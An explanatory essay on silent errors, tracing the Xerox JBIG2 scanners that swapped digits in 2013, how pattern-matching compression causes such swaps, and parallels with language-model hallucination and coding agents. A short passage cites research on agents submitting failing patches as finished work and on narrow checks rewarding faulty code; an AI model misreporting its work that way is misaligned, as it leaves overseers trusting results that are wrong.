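# Plausible but wrong: the Xerox JBIG2 scanning error and silent errors in AI-generated code

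## Loud errors, silent errors and the systems that make them

Machines that copy, calculate, translate or write can make loud or silent errors. A loud error is a wrong output that is obvious as soon as it appears, such as a crash, an error message or a visibly garbled page. A silent error is a wrong output that a given check does not flag, where a check is any step that could reveal an error, such as running a program, testing it, reading its output or comparing a copy with the original. In 2013 it emerged that Xerox office scanners had been replacing digits in scanned pages with other, legible digits. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use the case as a warning about machine-written text and code, arguing that an error that looks like a correct result can do more harm than an obvious failure.

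Vivian Voss argues in *Shallow Errors* that an absurd sentence in a translated instruction manual is safe because nobody who reads it will trust the electrical advice that follows. The dangerous error is a fluent mistranslation of a technical term, which a reviewer who does not know the subject will approve. Programmers have long made the same complaint about ordinary software. Coffee (2004) writes in *If Youre Going to Fail, Admit It* that a system that fails without an explanation is bad, but one that returns inaccurate results with no sign of trouble is worse. *What’s Worse Than Crashing?* reproduces a ranking of software failures that lists lost or corrupted data as worse than every kind of crash.

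The reason for such rankings is that stopping at the moment of the fault leaves the symptom next to the cause. If the program carries on, people act on the result and copy it into other documents, and other programs take it as input. The Turing Way, a guide to research practice, points out that when something finally breaks, the error message may have nothing to do with the original mistake.

Silent errors do not always do more harm than loud ones, though. A crash does immediate harm in software that has to keep running, and a wrong figure does no harm if nobody uses it. Avižienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, note that the same is true inside a computer, where a program may never use the faulty part of its state or may overwrite it before it affects anything. The harm from silent errors therefore depends on who relies on the output, for how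 long, and how many errors there are. That number depends on how often the system errs and how often the check misses an error.

### A wrong average

Suppose someone wants the average of a list of numbers and has this short program, in the programming language Python:

```
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(numbers)):
        total = total + numbers[i]
    return total / len(numbers)
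```

The loop in the middle should add every number in the list to the total. But Python counts positions from zero, so a loop that starts at position 1 skips the first number. Given the list 4, 8, 9, the program adds 8 and 9, divides by 3 and returns about 5.67 instead of the correct average, 7.

The simplest check is whether the program runs. It runs and returns a number, so the error is silent relative to that check. A test with a known answer can expose the error, depending on the list. Anyone who has worked out by hand that 4, 8, 9 should give 7 will see the program fail. But given 0, 6, 9, the program correctly returns 5, because skipping the zero doesn't change the result. A tester who used only that list would miss the error.

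Someone reading the code in a hurry may miss the fault, because a loop from 1 to the length of the list, a running total and a division look like the right way to calculate an average. The output also looks plausible, since 5.67 lies between the smallest number and the largest. A slower reader who remembers that Python numbers list items from 0 will notice the fault in the third line.

A tester can also catch this error without knowing the correct average. The order of a list should not affect its average, but this program returns 5.67 for 4, 8, 9 and 4 for 9, 8, 4, so at least one result must be wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call this kind of rule, which connects several runs of one program, a "metamorphic relation".

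If the programmer had instead slipped at the other end and let the loop run one position past the last number, Python would have halted on the first run with a message that the position does not exist. The two slips are about equally small and easy to make, and the second is loud only because Python has a built-in check for it.

"Silent" is therefore always short for "silent to this check", which can be defined more exactly using the idea of a test oracle, a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. Barr and colleagues treat an oracle D as a function that takes a record w of a program's inputs and outputs and returns true (accept) or false (reject). For some records, D may return nothing, leaving D(w) undefined. They also define a hypothetical oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody has except in trivial cases. In this notation, a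 silent error relative to D is a record for which G(w) is false but D(w) is true or undefined.

An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle can be both. An oracle that rejected every program would be sound but useless. Real checks make mistakes in both directions. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls it a false alarm when a tester believes a good program has failed, and a miss when the tester believes a faulty one has passed, as happens with a silent error.

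Barr and colleagues class crashes, which are loud errors, as blatant faults, because nobody needs further information to know that the program misbehaved. A person can recognise a crash without knowing what the program was for, but has to know something about averages, or about this list, to recognise that 5.67 is wrong. Silent errors seem to differ from loud ones in that only someone with information that the output does not contain can detect them.

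The terminology varies. Testers more often say "silent failure", which Ministry of Testing's glossary entry *Silent failure* defines as a system not behaving as expected while showing no visible error, alert or warning. Avižienis et al. use that phrase only for a system that delivers no output, and call a failure "unsignaled" when a system gives a wrong result without a warning.

### Compression and the blurred photograph

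Scanners and cameras produce more data than most people want to store, so software compresses it. Lossless compression lets software restore the original exactly. One simple method replaces repetition with a count. If a row of a scanned page has 2,000 white dots, the file records "white, 2,000 times" instead of storing each dot.

Lossy compression can make files far smaller by discarding information and rebuilding an approximation of the original. For a photograph, it might keep the broad areas of light and colour and drop the finest texture, which few viewers miss.

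When lossy compression goes too far, the familiar result is a blurred photograph with smeared edges and illegible small print. This is a loud error, which the viewer can recognise without the original. Someone who cannot read the total in a blurred picture of a receipt will look for the receipt itself.

But only some lossy methods cause blur, and the definition doesn't require it. A method could instead fill the gap with a sharp, complete shape taken from somewhere else. It would discard just as much information, but the reader would have no reason to check the original.

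### How language models produce text and code

A language model predicts text, including code, one token at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words that the software converts into whole numbers. The model proposes a likely next token, the software adds it to the text, and the step repeats until the answer is complete. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the usual example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". By the same process, a larger model can follow a description of a Python function with the function's first line.

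The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build this ability in stages. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding answers that people prefer and, for tasks such as mathematics and code, answers that a computer can verify. Verification trains the model to be correct, but only in the ways that the check tests. If the only test for an averaging program were the list 0, 6, 9, the faulty version above would earn the full reward.

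Pre-training provides no such signal because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the model is trained on examples of fluent language without labels for true and false. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. But a person's birthday is arbitrary, and a model that was not trained on the date can still produce one in the right format. Researchers call this kind of plausible falsehood a "hallucination".

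Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, formalize this idea. They divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors, so a text can be plausible and still be wrong. They then prove, for a simplified setting, that the hallucination rate after pre-training should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result applies to a model that has not been post-trained and cannot look anything up.

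In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the errors come from fitting a model to the overall distribution of language, regardless of the order in which it produces words. They advise against blaming the piece-by-piece method, since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

An output is plausible if it has the form of a correct output, even if it is wrong. If a program is meant to average 4, 8 and 9, an answer of 5.67 is plausible, although the correct answer is 7, while −300 is implausible. Correctness depends on something outside the output, such as the page that was scanned, the numbers in the list or the purpose of the program. A correct output can also seem implausible. An average of 1.7 children per family may seem absurd to someone new to averages, and a check that rejected it for that reason would raise a false alarm.

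Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes a harsher view of current systems in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. He calls them "plausibility engines", arguing that their makers optimise for things like speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, which are not the same as truth. This fairly describes some of the pressures on developers, but it leaves out the rewards for verifiable answers.

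Code can be plausible in this sense. The faulty line in the averaging program, which starts the loop at position 1, is correct in many other programs, such as those that compare each item in a list with the one before it. A current model would hardly ever fail at such a small task, but a large program has many more places where a familiar line might be wrong.

### Coding agents, patches and tests

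A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits software over many steps. The model itself only produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool, such as a command that runs a program. Surrounding software carries out each request and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for one such agent, describes three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, taking action and verifying the results, for example by running tests.

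This loop changes which errors a person sees. *Coding agents*, a workshop guide, observes that faulty code either will not run or runs and does the wrong thing. The guide's answer to both is that an agent can run the code it wrote, see an error, fix it and try again. This works well for code that will not run. But the faulty averaging program runs without an error, so the agent will catch the fault only if it also compares the output with something. Agents therefore remove many loud errors before anyone looks at the code, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be silent, even if there are far fewer errors overall.

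Much of an agent's work is writing patches, which are sets of changes to existing code, usually meant to fix a fault. The patch for the averaging program would only change the 1 in the third line to a 0.

Programmers check whether a patch works by running a test suite, a collection of automatic checks that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Sometimes they also have a reference program, which they accept as correct and use to check the behaviour of another program. Python's own averaging function could serve as the reference here, and comparing the two on a few thousand random lists would expose the fault almost immediately. Barr and colleagues describe a weaker alternative, the "pseudo-oracle", which is a second version written independently by someone else. If the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree because they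 share a mistake.

Code can go through several checks, so a description of an error as "silent" should specify which check missed it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses "silent failures" for patches that pass their tests but leave a security weakness in the code. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), the patches fail the tests, but they are silent because the agent submits them as finished work. Running the test suite would reveal the faults in these patches but not the security weaknesses.

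The cases below are ordered by the check that the error escapes. They start with pages that look right to a reader who does not have the original, then move to code that runs without an error message, patches that an agent submits as finished or that pass a test suite, and finally programs that a reviewer approves.

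## The Xerox scanners that changed digits

The fullest record of the scanner affair is David Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, a web page he published at the start of August 2013 and kept updating, with a last dated entry for March 2015. In 2013 Kriesel was a computer science PhD student at the University of Bonn, according to TechCentral.ie's *Xerox scanners found to sometimes alter numbers* (2013). He tells his own side of the dispute with Xerox, but the company reproduced his results on its own machines and eventually confirmed them publicly.

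### The floor plan, the cost table and the test page

On 24 July 2013, Kriesel and others scanned a construction plan at a company that used Xerox WorkCentres (office machines that scan, copy, print and fax), then printed the scan. Each room on the plan had a small box giving its area. Three of the boxes read 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the printout, all three read 14.13.

The wrong numbers were sharp and neatly placed in their boxes, and only the drawing around them showed the error. One room was labelled about 22 square metres, while the clearly much larger room next to it was labelled about 14.

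Kriesel concluded that the machine was replacing whole patches of the picture with other patches, because its compression software stored one shape and reused it wherever it classified another shape as the same. He had ruled out text recognition, which turns a picture of a page into searchable characters and often misreads digits, because he had switched it off and the files contained only images.

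He scanned the plan repeatedly on two models. The WorkCentre 7535 produced the same wrong numbers every time, while the WorkCentre 7556 produced different ones on each of three runs. Comparing two scans of the same page would therefore have exposed the problem on the 7556 but not on the 7535, where both scans would have contained the same errors.

A second example came from a table of costs that the 7535 had scanned several weeks earlier. A 65 in the second column had become an 85. Costs in such tables usually ascend, and the 85 broke the sequence. The false 8 had a dent in its left side that a 6 lacks, so it was a complete 8 and not a 6 with a few stray dots. When Kriesel published the table as evidence of the error, readers wrote to tell him that a 60 near the top right had also become an 80, which he had apparently missed.

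Both discoveries depended on luck, because the numbers happened to be ones that could be checked against something else on the page. A reader can't check an isolated figure, such as an account number, this way. So Kriesel printed a page of known numbers in 7-point Arial, about the size of a footnote, scanned it on the 7535, ran text recognition on the scan and compared the result with what he had printed. Since text recognition makes mistakes of its own, he checked the differences by eye. Many of the sixes had become eights, often right beside sixes that had scanned correctly. The Recycler's *Xerox MFPs and scanners can alter numbers on scanned documents* quotes an early version of his post, in which he said he could reliably reproduce the error with 7-point and 8-point digits at 200 dots per inch (DPI).

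### What Xerox said, and when

Kriesel told Xerox about the problem on 25 July. He reports that over the following week, nobody at any level of Xerox support had heard of it. Neither had the Xerox staff who visited the site, though some of them later reproduced the errors on their own machines. On 1 August, still without a solution, he wrote his first post. Within days it had drawn about 200,000 visits and many emails from people whose Xerox machines had the same problem.

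One of those readers found a clue that Xerox's support staff had missed. Kriesel reports in *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines* that the administration page of a ColorQube 9203, another Xerox model, had a small notice about character substitution beside the "normal" compression setting. When the reader chose a higher setting, the number of wrong digits fell drastically, and Kriesel found the same on his 7535. Oddly, the scans also became harder to read, and some characters became illegible. He still thought this an improvement, because some errors that would have gone unnoticed were now visible, which would prompt the user to scan the page again.

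On the afternoon of 6 August, Kriesel spoke by telephone with Rick Dastin, the Xerox vice president in charge of office products, and Francis Tse, an imaging architect at the company. According to Kriesel's *Conference call with Xerox*, they said Xerox knew about the substitutions and had accepted them in exchange for very small files. They mainly blamed support staff who did not know the machines. "Normal" was the lowest of three quality settings, below "higher" and "highest". It was not the factory default, so somebody at the company where Kriesel found the error must have selected it.

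Kriesel objected to calling the setting "normal", because users would assume that it was good enough. More generally, he said that if someone gave him a document in JBIG2, the image format in these files, and he claimed that it was incorrect, "you can't prove me wrong". According to Kriesel's notes, which he wrote up from memory, Tse agreed and called it a matter of probability.

At this stage the problem looked like a documented limitation with a misleading label, and Kriesel himself wrote that the substitution was "no bug". Xerox went further on 7 August. In *Update on Scanning Issue*, a post on the company's blog, Dastin told customers "You will not see a character substitution issue" as long as they scanned with the factory settings. He promised a guide to restoring those settings and a patch that would disable the highest-compression mode. The Register (2013) reported the next day that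 he had told the BBC that 14 models going back to 2005 used JBIG2, that Xerox had known of possible problems for years, and that the problem was a minor one that the manual already mentioned.

Kurt Pfeifle, a commenter on the Xerox blog, found a warning in a user guide's sections on faxing, workflow scanning and email that "character substitution errors may occur" with some originals. Dastin replied that the mode was for jobs such as storing many low-quality images for quick visual reference or sending images over slow connections. Xerox expected most customers to use the default setting or a better one for important documents full of numbers. This design is reasonable if customers know about it. But the warning was in a manual of about 300 pages and on a screen that only an administrator was likely to open, and the person reading a scan might never have used the machine.

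Evidence against the assurance about factory settings was already appearing in the comments on the same blog post. On 8 August, the commenter j.colbert reported tests on two other models, the WorkCentre 7655 and 5665, in which digits changed even at the highest quality. Xerox replied that it had looked at the images and was "confident this is not character substitution".

The next day Kriesel got wrong digits on a WorkCentre 7545 in Bonn with the compression at "higher", the factory default, and the resolution at 300 DPI, above Xerox's recommended minimum of 200 DPI. He waited to publish until Xerox had reproduced the error on a 7545 in the United States. On 11 August he tried the one remaining setting, "highest", and it changed digits too, as he reported in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*. The three settings produced files of 21, 34 and 67 kilobytes,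 so he knew that the machine was applying different amounts of compression. In all his tests, a single page was enough to show the error. This time he gave Xerox three hours before he published.

Xerox conceded the point that evening. Its statement is timed at 6 pm US Eastern time on 11 August, which was midnight in Germany, so Kriesel's chronology dates the confirmation to 12 August. Dastin now wrote that the default and highest settings made substitution much less likely but, because of a software bug, did not rule it out. He and Tse also telephoned Kriesel in Bonn. Kriesel then wrote in a short post, *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug*, that the bug affected every compression setting on a large number of devices, and that he was glad not to be remembered as "the guy too dumb to read the manual". By his account, the bug was eight years old.

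Xerox's scanners therefore had two separate faults. At the "normal" setting, they could swap characters by design, which Xerox had documented, though not prominently. At "higher" and "highest", they were not supposed to swap characters, but a bug meant that even customers who followed Xerox's warning could get wrong digits. The patch Xerox described on 7 August would have removed only the "normal" setting. The bug would have remained in the other two, and Xerox would have assured customers that the problem was gone.

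Even after the confirmation, Xerox maintained that the problem mainly concerned what it called "stress documents". In a question-and-answer sheet issued on 13 August, Xerox (2013) described these as pages with some combination of small fonts, poor legibility and stray dots, or pages already scanned several times. It said that substitution in normal office documents was "unlikely" at factory settings, whereas a week earlier it had said that this would not happen. Kriesel disputed the emphasis on poor originals, since the machines also changed characters that were small but perfectly readable. The two positions are compatible, because his 7-point digits count as a small font. But people use small type on floor plans and in cost tables because these hold a lot of numbers, so Xerox's category includes many of the documents in which a wrong digit matters most. The sheet also includes a question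 about how common the problem is, but Xerox's answer gives no figure.

The fault was confined to scanning to a digital file and faxing over the internet. Dastin explained that these shared the same processing path, while ordinary photocopying, printing and faxing over a telephone line used other methods. Another Xerox employee added that scans saved in TIFF, an older image format, were safe because they did not use JBIG2. Writers who retell the story often call the machine a photocopier, which is correct, but the fault was in its scanning function.

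### The patch and the pages already scanned

Xerox asked Kriesel to test the patch on his own originals. On 19 August he found that it removed shape matching entirely, which eliminated the wrong digits. Xerox released the first patches on 22 August, and those for other models followed in waves. Xerox listed the affected products as four ColorQube series, about a dozen WorkCentre models and series, the WorkCentrePro 2XX series and the BookMark 40 and 55. Kriesel, citing figures from resellers, estimated that hundreds of thousands of the machines were in use.

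Nobody knows how many of the machines received the patch. Xerox sold through a decentralised network and had no complete list of its customers, so it tried to reach them through the press. It did not recall the machines or force an update. When a woman in Sydney wrote to the Xerox blog in January 2014, worried about hospitals, an employee told her that patches deployed around the world had resolved the issue "many months ago". The employee did not distinguish between releasing a patch and installing it. Kriesel suspected that hundreds of thousands of machines were still running the old software.

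A patch only helps with future scans. When an affected machine replaced a digit, it did not save the original digit's dots in the file, so no later software can recover them. If the paper still exists, someone can scan it again or compare it with the file by eye. Otherwise, only indirect checks remain, such as seeing whether a column adds up or looking for another copy of the document. Because a swapped digit looks just like a correct one, readers also have reason to doubt pages that were scanned correctly.

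Kriesel concluded from this that the reused parts of such scans have no legal value, whether or not they contain an error, though he calls this an amateur's legal assessment. His conclusion seems too strong, because a court could presumably still give some weight to a scan that agreed with other records. But the scan's owner would have to find those records, and someone who wanted to dispute a figure would have a good reason to do so.

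Companies began to approach him in confidence. They wanted to repair their archives, keep the matter quiet and preserve any claim to compensation. He warned them that these aims could conflict, because a company that fixed the problem carelessly might destroy the evidence it would need for a claim.

### Rules for scans that replace paper

TR-03138, also called RESISCAN, is a technical guideline from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) on "replacement scanning", in which an organisation scans its paper documents and then destroys them. Since 16 March 2015, the BSI has had a rule against the kind of compression that Xerox used. The wording appears in *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content* (Johnson, 2015), an article for the PDF Association, an industry body.

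Despite the article's title, the rule it quotes covered more than lossy compression. It prohibited pattern matching and substitution, in which one stored shape stands in for every similar character, and soft pattern matching, which also records how each character differs from the stored shape and so allows exact recovery. *Is JBIG2 soon banned?*, by the software vendor PDF Tools, read the rule as excluding both lossy and lossless JBIG2. Johnson thought the rule did not affect JBIG2 files made without any pattern matching, which fits its wording better.

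A later version of the guideline, BSI (2017), explains why it prohibits all "symbol coding" and names the JBIG2 standard in a footnote. If the software matches shapes imprecisely or has a fault, the scan may differ from the original in meaning, for example because characters have changed places. The BSI rejects even correct software because nobody can determine with certainty that the scan matches the paper. Kriesel had made a similar point to Tse on the telephone.

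The same paragraph accepts lossy compression in general. The BSI therefore tolerated scans that lose some detail, but not scans that might contain the wrong character. Its rules on quality control may help to explain why. Organisations must look for faults such as missing pages, poor legibility and damaged files, and they may inspect only a sample of ordinary documents in large volumes. An inspector who follows these rules will catch a blurred page but will probably miss a crisp 8 that was a 6 in the original, so it makes sense to prohibit the method that causes such errors.

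According to BSI, its guideline does not cover long-term storage and is only a recommendation unless a law gives it more weight. Summaries of the rule tend to overstate its force. Kriesel's chronology describes it as a ban on JBIG2 for archiving, and Johnson calls it mandatory for federal agencies. BSI's checklist for auditors, *Ersetzendes Scannen (RESISCAN) Anlage P* (2020), does not include the full prohibition. It asks auditors only to confirm that an organisation has taken care to choose suitable compression, but it keeps the more general safeguard that nobody may destroy the originals until the quality check is complete.

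The Swiss office that coordinates the permanent archiving of electronic records has advised against using JBIG2 in PDF documents. The US National Archives has a broader rule. It does not accept digitised records in PDF if lossy compression was used, citing both JBIG2 and JPEG, the usual format for photographs, as examples. It objects to any loss of information, so it does not distinguish between compression that blurs a page and compression that can change a digit.

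### Documented errors and feared harms

The documented errors are the wrong room areas, the altered costs, the errors on the test pages, and similar errors reported by other owners. Kriesel marks some of the owners' reports as hearsay in *Other Xerox devices reportedly affected* because he had not reproduced the errors himself. The cause is not in dispute, because Xerox admitted that there was a bug in every setting.

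The harms that made the story famous were ones people feared could happen. Kriesel's list included incorrect invoices, bridges built from faulty plans and wrong doses of medicine, and he says he first published because he feared for people's lives. *Copy Machines* (Shortt, 2013), a notice for computer security staff, mentioned military, medical and construction work "where lives could be impacted". A commenter on Xerox's blog, who looked after about 500 of its machines for a large Canadian city, asked readers to imagine a building collapsing because a copy of the plans showed the wrong load. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* repeated Kriesel's fears about medicine and bridges, also as possibilities.

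None of these accounts identifies an injury, a structural failure or a financial loss caused by a swapped digit. Kriesel comes closest to reporting damage when he says that some companies were already certain they had a huge problem, and that security was critical in a few of these cases. He had promised the companies anonymity and gives no details.

It is hard to say how reassuring that is. A person who acted on a wrong figure would have had little reason to suspect the scanner, and the companies that did suspect it wanted to avoid publicity. But many of the wrong digits must have been harmless, either because nobody used them or because somebody noticed, as Kriesel did, that a large room could not be smaller than its neighbour. Serious accidents also tend to bring investigators, who go back to the original plans or prescriptions. If swapped digits had often caused such accidents during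 those eight years, at least one case would probably have become known. Smaller losses, such as an invoice paid at 85 instead of 65, could easily have gone unnoticed.

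## How JBIG2 compression replaces a 6 with an 8

Kriesel blamed the wrong digits on the reuse of stored shapes, which is a standard feature of JBIG2, a format for compressing images made only of black and white dots. The idea is older than the format. Ye and Cosman cite a version from 1974 in *Fast and Memory Efficient Text Image Compression With JBIG2* (2003), and Bell Laboratories published another in *Coding of Two-Level Pictures by Pattern Matching and Substitution* (1983). Conventional methods save space by predicting each dot from its neighbours. Reusing whole shapes can save much more, because a page with 3,000 characters may have fewer than 100 different ones. In *The Emerging JBIG2 Standard* (1998), Howard and colleagues expected JBIG2 to compress pages up to three times as much as existing formats without loss, and up to eight times as much with a loss that readers would not notice.

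### From a page to a list of shapes

An encoder is software that compresses a page, and a decoder rebuilds the page from the compressed file. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Lossy/lossless coding of bi-level images* (2004), an amendment to the JBIG2 standard, describes encoding as a series of steps, some of them optional.

The encoder first turns the page into a grid of black and white pixels. A scanner's sensor measures shades of grey, so the software picks a cut-off shade and turns every darker pixel black and the rest white. It may then remove stray specks, smooth ragged edges and straighten a page scanned at an angle.

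Next, the encoder finds the areas of text and cuts them into pieces by tracing the outline of each group of touching black pixels. Most groups are single characters. An "i" comes out as two pieces, so Ye and Cosman's encoder rejoins the dot and the stem.

The encoder then compares each piece with the symbol dictionary, the list of shapes it has stored so far. It skips any shape with a clearly different height or width to save time, then lines the piece up with each remaining shape and counts the pixels where one is black and the other white. If that count is below a preset limit, the matching threshold, the encoder treats the two as the same character.

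When the encoder finds a match, it saves only the number of the stored shape and the position of the piece on the page. Otherwise, it adds the piece to the dictionary as a new shape and saves the new shape's number and the piece's position. A decoder rebuilds the page by looking up each number and drawing that shape at the saved position. Engineers call this method pattern matching and substitution.

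### A 6 and an 8 on a small grid

The first two grids show a 6 and an 8, each five pixels wide and seven high, where 1 is black and 0 is white. The third grid has a 1 wherever the two digits differ.

```
   6         8       difference
 01110     01110       00000
 10000     10001       00001
 10000     10001       00001
 11110     01110       10000
 10001     10001       00000
 10001     10001       00000
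 01110     01110       00000
```

The 6 and the 8 differ in 3 of 35 pixels, or 8.6%. An encoder that tolerates a 10% difference treats them as the same character, while one that tolerates only 5% treats them as different.

Suppose the page contains the number 86 and the encoder tolerates differences of up to 10% between shapes. It processes the 8 first and, because the dictionary is empty, stores it as shape 1. Then it compares the 6 with shape 1, finds a difference of 8.6% and accepts the match. The file now refers to shape 1 in both places, so the decoder produces 88. If the page had contained 68, the encoder would have stored the 6 first and the decoder would have produced 66.

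JBIG2 compression can replace a perfect 6 with an 8 but keep a slightly damaged 6. If the scan had lost the middle pixel of the bottom row, the 6 would have differed from the 8 in 4 pixels, or 11.4%. The encoder would have rejected the match and stored the damaged 6 as shape 2. A perfect 6 later on the page would then differ from shape 2 by 1 pixel and from shape 1, the 8, by 3, so an encoder that picks the closest match would use shape 2. This may be why Kriesel found false eights right beside correct sixes on his test page, although he could not inspect the Xerox software to check.

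### Why small type leaves no safe threshold

Lowering the threshold to 5% solves the problem in this example, but scanned copies of the same digit also differ from each other. A pixel on the edge of a character covers some ink and some paper, so a tiny shift of the page can change whether it comes out black or white. Langley warns in the documentation for *jbig2enc*, an open-source encoder, that no two scanned copies of the letter "a" look quite the same. According to Leptonica (2008), the image-processing library that encoder relies on, almost all the differences between such copies are at their edges.

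On the small grid, every stroke is one pixel wide, so every black pixel is at an edge. Suppose a second 6 on the page gains a pixel at the top right, loses the last pixel of its middle stroke and loses one from its bottom row:

```
 01111
 10000
 10000
 11100
 10001
 10001
 00110
```

The scanned 6 still looks like a 6, but it differs from the clean 6 in 3 of 35 pixels, as many as the 8 does. No threshold for differing pixels can therefore accept this 6 and reject the 8. An encoder that tolerates a 5% difference will reject both matches, and one that tolerates 10% will accept both.

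Rejecting a true match makes the file larger, because the encoder has to store another 6, but it does not put a wrong character on the page. If the threshold is so strict that most characters get their own entry, the dictionary saves little space.

Larger characters make the choice easier. If both digits double in height and width, the area where they differ still covers 8.6% of the grid. But noise occurs along the outline, which only doubles in length while the grid's area quadruples, so the share of pixels it affects falls by half.

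Seven-point type is about 29 pixels high at 300 DPI and 19 at 200 DPI, including room for the tails of letters such as "p". The digits alone are about 21 and 14 pixels high, or three times and twice the height of the small grid. The table enlarges the grid to these sizes and uses an illustrative noise level, at which two copies of a 6 differ by one pixel for every four pixels of outline.

| Type and resolution | Grid | Difference between a 6 and an 8 | Difference between two 6s |
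|---|---|---|---|
| 7-point at 200 DPI | 10 × 14 | 12 pixels (8.6%) | 20 pixels (14.3%) |
| 7-point at 300 DPI | 15 × 21 | 27 pixels (8.6%) | 30 pixels (9.5%) |
| 14-point at 300 DPI | 30 × 42 | 108 pixels (8.6%) | 60 pixels (4.8%) |

For the 14-point digits, a threshold of about 7% would accept the second 6 and reject the 8. For the 7-point digits, any threshold loose enough to accept the second 6 would also accept the 8. Halving the noise would allow a threshold that separates the second 6 from the 8 at both resolutions, but the margin would be narrow at 200 DPI, and some copies would be noisier than others. The 2004 ISO/IEC amendment calls for at least 300 DPI, partly to reduce matching errors, whereas Xerox recommended at least 200.

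Ye and Cosman measured the trade-off between errors and file size on 12 scanned pages of mostly ordinary text, ten at 300 DPI and two at 200. When their encoder tolerated a 20% difference, about 3% of characters came out wrong, and the encoder often confused "b" with "h" and "i" with "l". Tightening the threshold to 10% reduced the error rate to about 0.1% but made the average file about 65% larger.

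Ye and Cosman found that pages looked confusing at the looser setting. A page of 2,000 characters would have about 60 errors, enough for a reader to realise that the scan was faulty. The stricter setting would leave about two, which a reader could easily miss. Tightening the threshold therefore prevents most errors but makes the remaining ones harder to notice. Wrong digits are also harder to notice than wrong letters, because an "h" in place of a "b" usually produces a misspelled word, while an 8 in place of a 6 produces another number.

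Encoders can also use better tests than a plain pixel count. One option in the amendment gives more weight to differing pixels that are clustered, since noise tends to be scattered. On the small grid, two of the three pixels that separate the 6 from the 8 touch each other, while none of the three noisy pixels in the second 6 touch. If each differing pixel scores one point, plus one for every differing pixel that touches it, the 8 scores 5 and the noisy 6 scores 3, so a limit of 4 would separate them.

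Another test counts the holes in each character. A 6 has one and an 8 has two, so an encoder that required equal counts would never match a clean 6 with a clean 8. Ye and Cosman combined this with two other quick shape tests. At the 20% threshold, errors fell from about 3% to 0.25%, while files grew by a third. Hole counting can still fail on small type, where a little noise may close the gap in a 6 and create a second hole.

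On Kriesel's floor plan, 21.11 became 14.13. The Xerox software was probably matching pieces larger than a digit, such as a whole number or the box around it. JBIG2 allows this because a symbol need not be a single character. Single-digit swaps do not easily explain the change, because a 2 and a 1 look so different that a count of differing pixels should keep them apart. Two boxes with identical frames and mostly white interiors, however, could differ in only a small share of their pixels, even with different numbers inside.

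### Why the 8 is clean and the 6 is gone

The false 8 looks convincing because the encoder copied it from a real 8 in the same document. It therefore has the right typeface and size, and the same slight roughness as the characters around it. That is why Kriesel's false eights had the dent of a real 8.

The amendment suggests choosing the best shape from several similar ones and advises against a simple average. This makes the page look better when all the shapes are copies of the same character. But if 6s and 8s are grouped together by mistake, averaging them could leave a smudged digit that might alert a reader to the error, while choosing one shape removes that clue.

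After the substitution, the file stores the false 8 the same way as a real one, as a shape number and a position. It contains nothing about the original 6 or how closely it matched the 8's shape. Someone who opened the file could see that two digits share a shape, but two genuine eights can share one too. The decoder cannot detect the error either, since it correctly draws the shape that the file specifies.

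### Storing the difference as well

JBIG2 also has a safer method, soft pattern matching, which starts in the same way but saves what the decoder needs to correct the stored shape. For the 6 in the example, the file would contain the number of the stored 8, a position and the information in the difference grid. The decoder draws the 8, then restores the original 6 by removing the two black pixels that close the gap at the upper right and adding one at the left end of the middle row.

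Let A be the 6, B the stored 8 and D the difference grid. XOR, written ⊕, compares two grids pixel by pixel and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The encoder calculates D = A ⊕ B, and the decoder recovers the original as B ⊕ D = A. This works for any A and B, so a poor match makes the file larger but does not change the page. The matching threshold affects only how well the file compresses.

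A JBIG2 encoder codes the original character pixel by pixel, using the stored shape to predict each one, instead of storing a list of pixels to flip. The standard calls this refinement coding. Pixels that match the prediction take up very little space, and the others take up more.

An encoder can also refine only some characters. Langley's encoder has a setting that leaves small differences uncorrected, and he suggests a tolerance of 10 pixels at 300 DPI. In the table, a 7-point 6 and 8 differ by 27 pixels at that resolution, so the encoder would correct the mistake of swapping one for the other. But the decoded image is guaranteed to match the original scan exactly only if the encoder corrects every differing pixel.

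Refinement can cancel much of the space saved by reusing shapes. Langley compressed 90 pages from a book in three ways. Coding each page losslessly without a dictionary took 3.44 million bytes, and reusing shapes without correction took 1.08 million. Correcting every character that was wrong by more than 10 pixels raised the total to 3.38 million. Refinement probably adds less than this in normal use, because he had enlarged the pages to 600 DPI, and he recommends a tolerance of about 40 pixels at that resolution.

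Ye and Cosman got better results with a version of soft matching that ignored small differences unless they changed the number of holes or separate pieces in a character. It got 0.04% of characters wrong, compared with 0.25% for plain substitution with the extra shape tests, and its files were about as small. But it took 156 seconds per page instead of 10 on their 200-megahertz computer. That delay would have been a serious drawback in an office scanner, though a faster processor would have shortened it.

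### The format and the encoder

Kriesel argues that the fault was in Xerox's encoder, which lost information where it should not have, and not in JBIG2 itself. He calls JBIG2 a "decompression instruction", meaning that it defines how to turn a file back into a picture and leaves the choice of compression method to the encoder.

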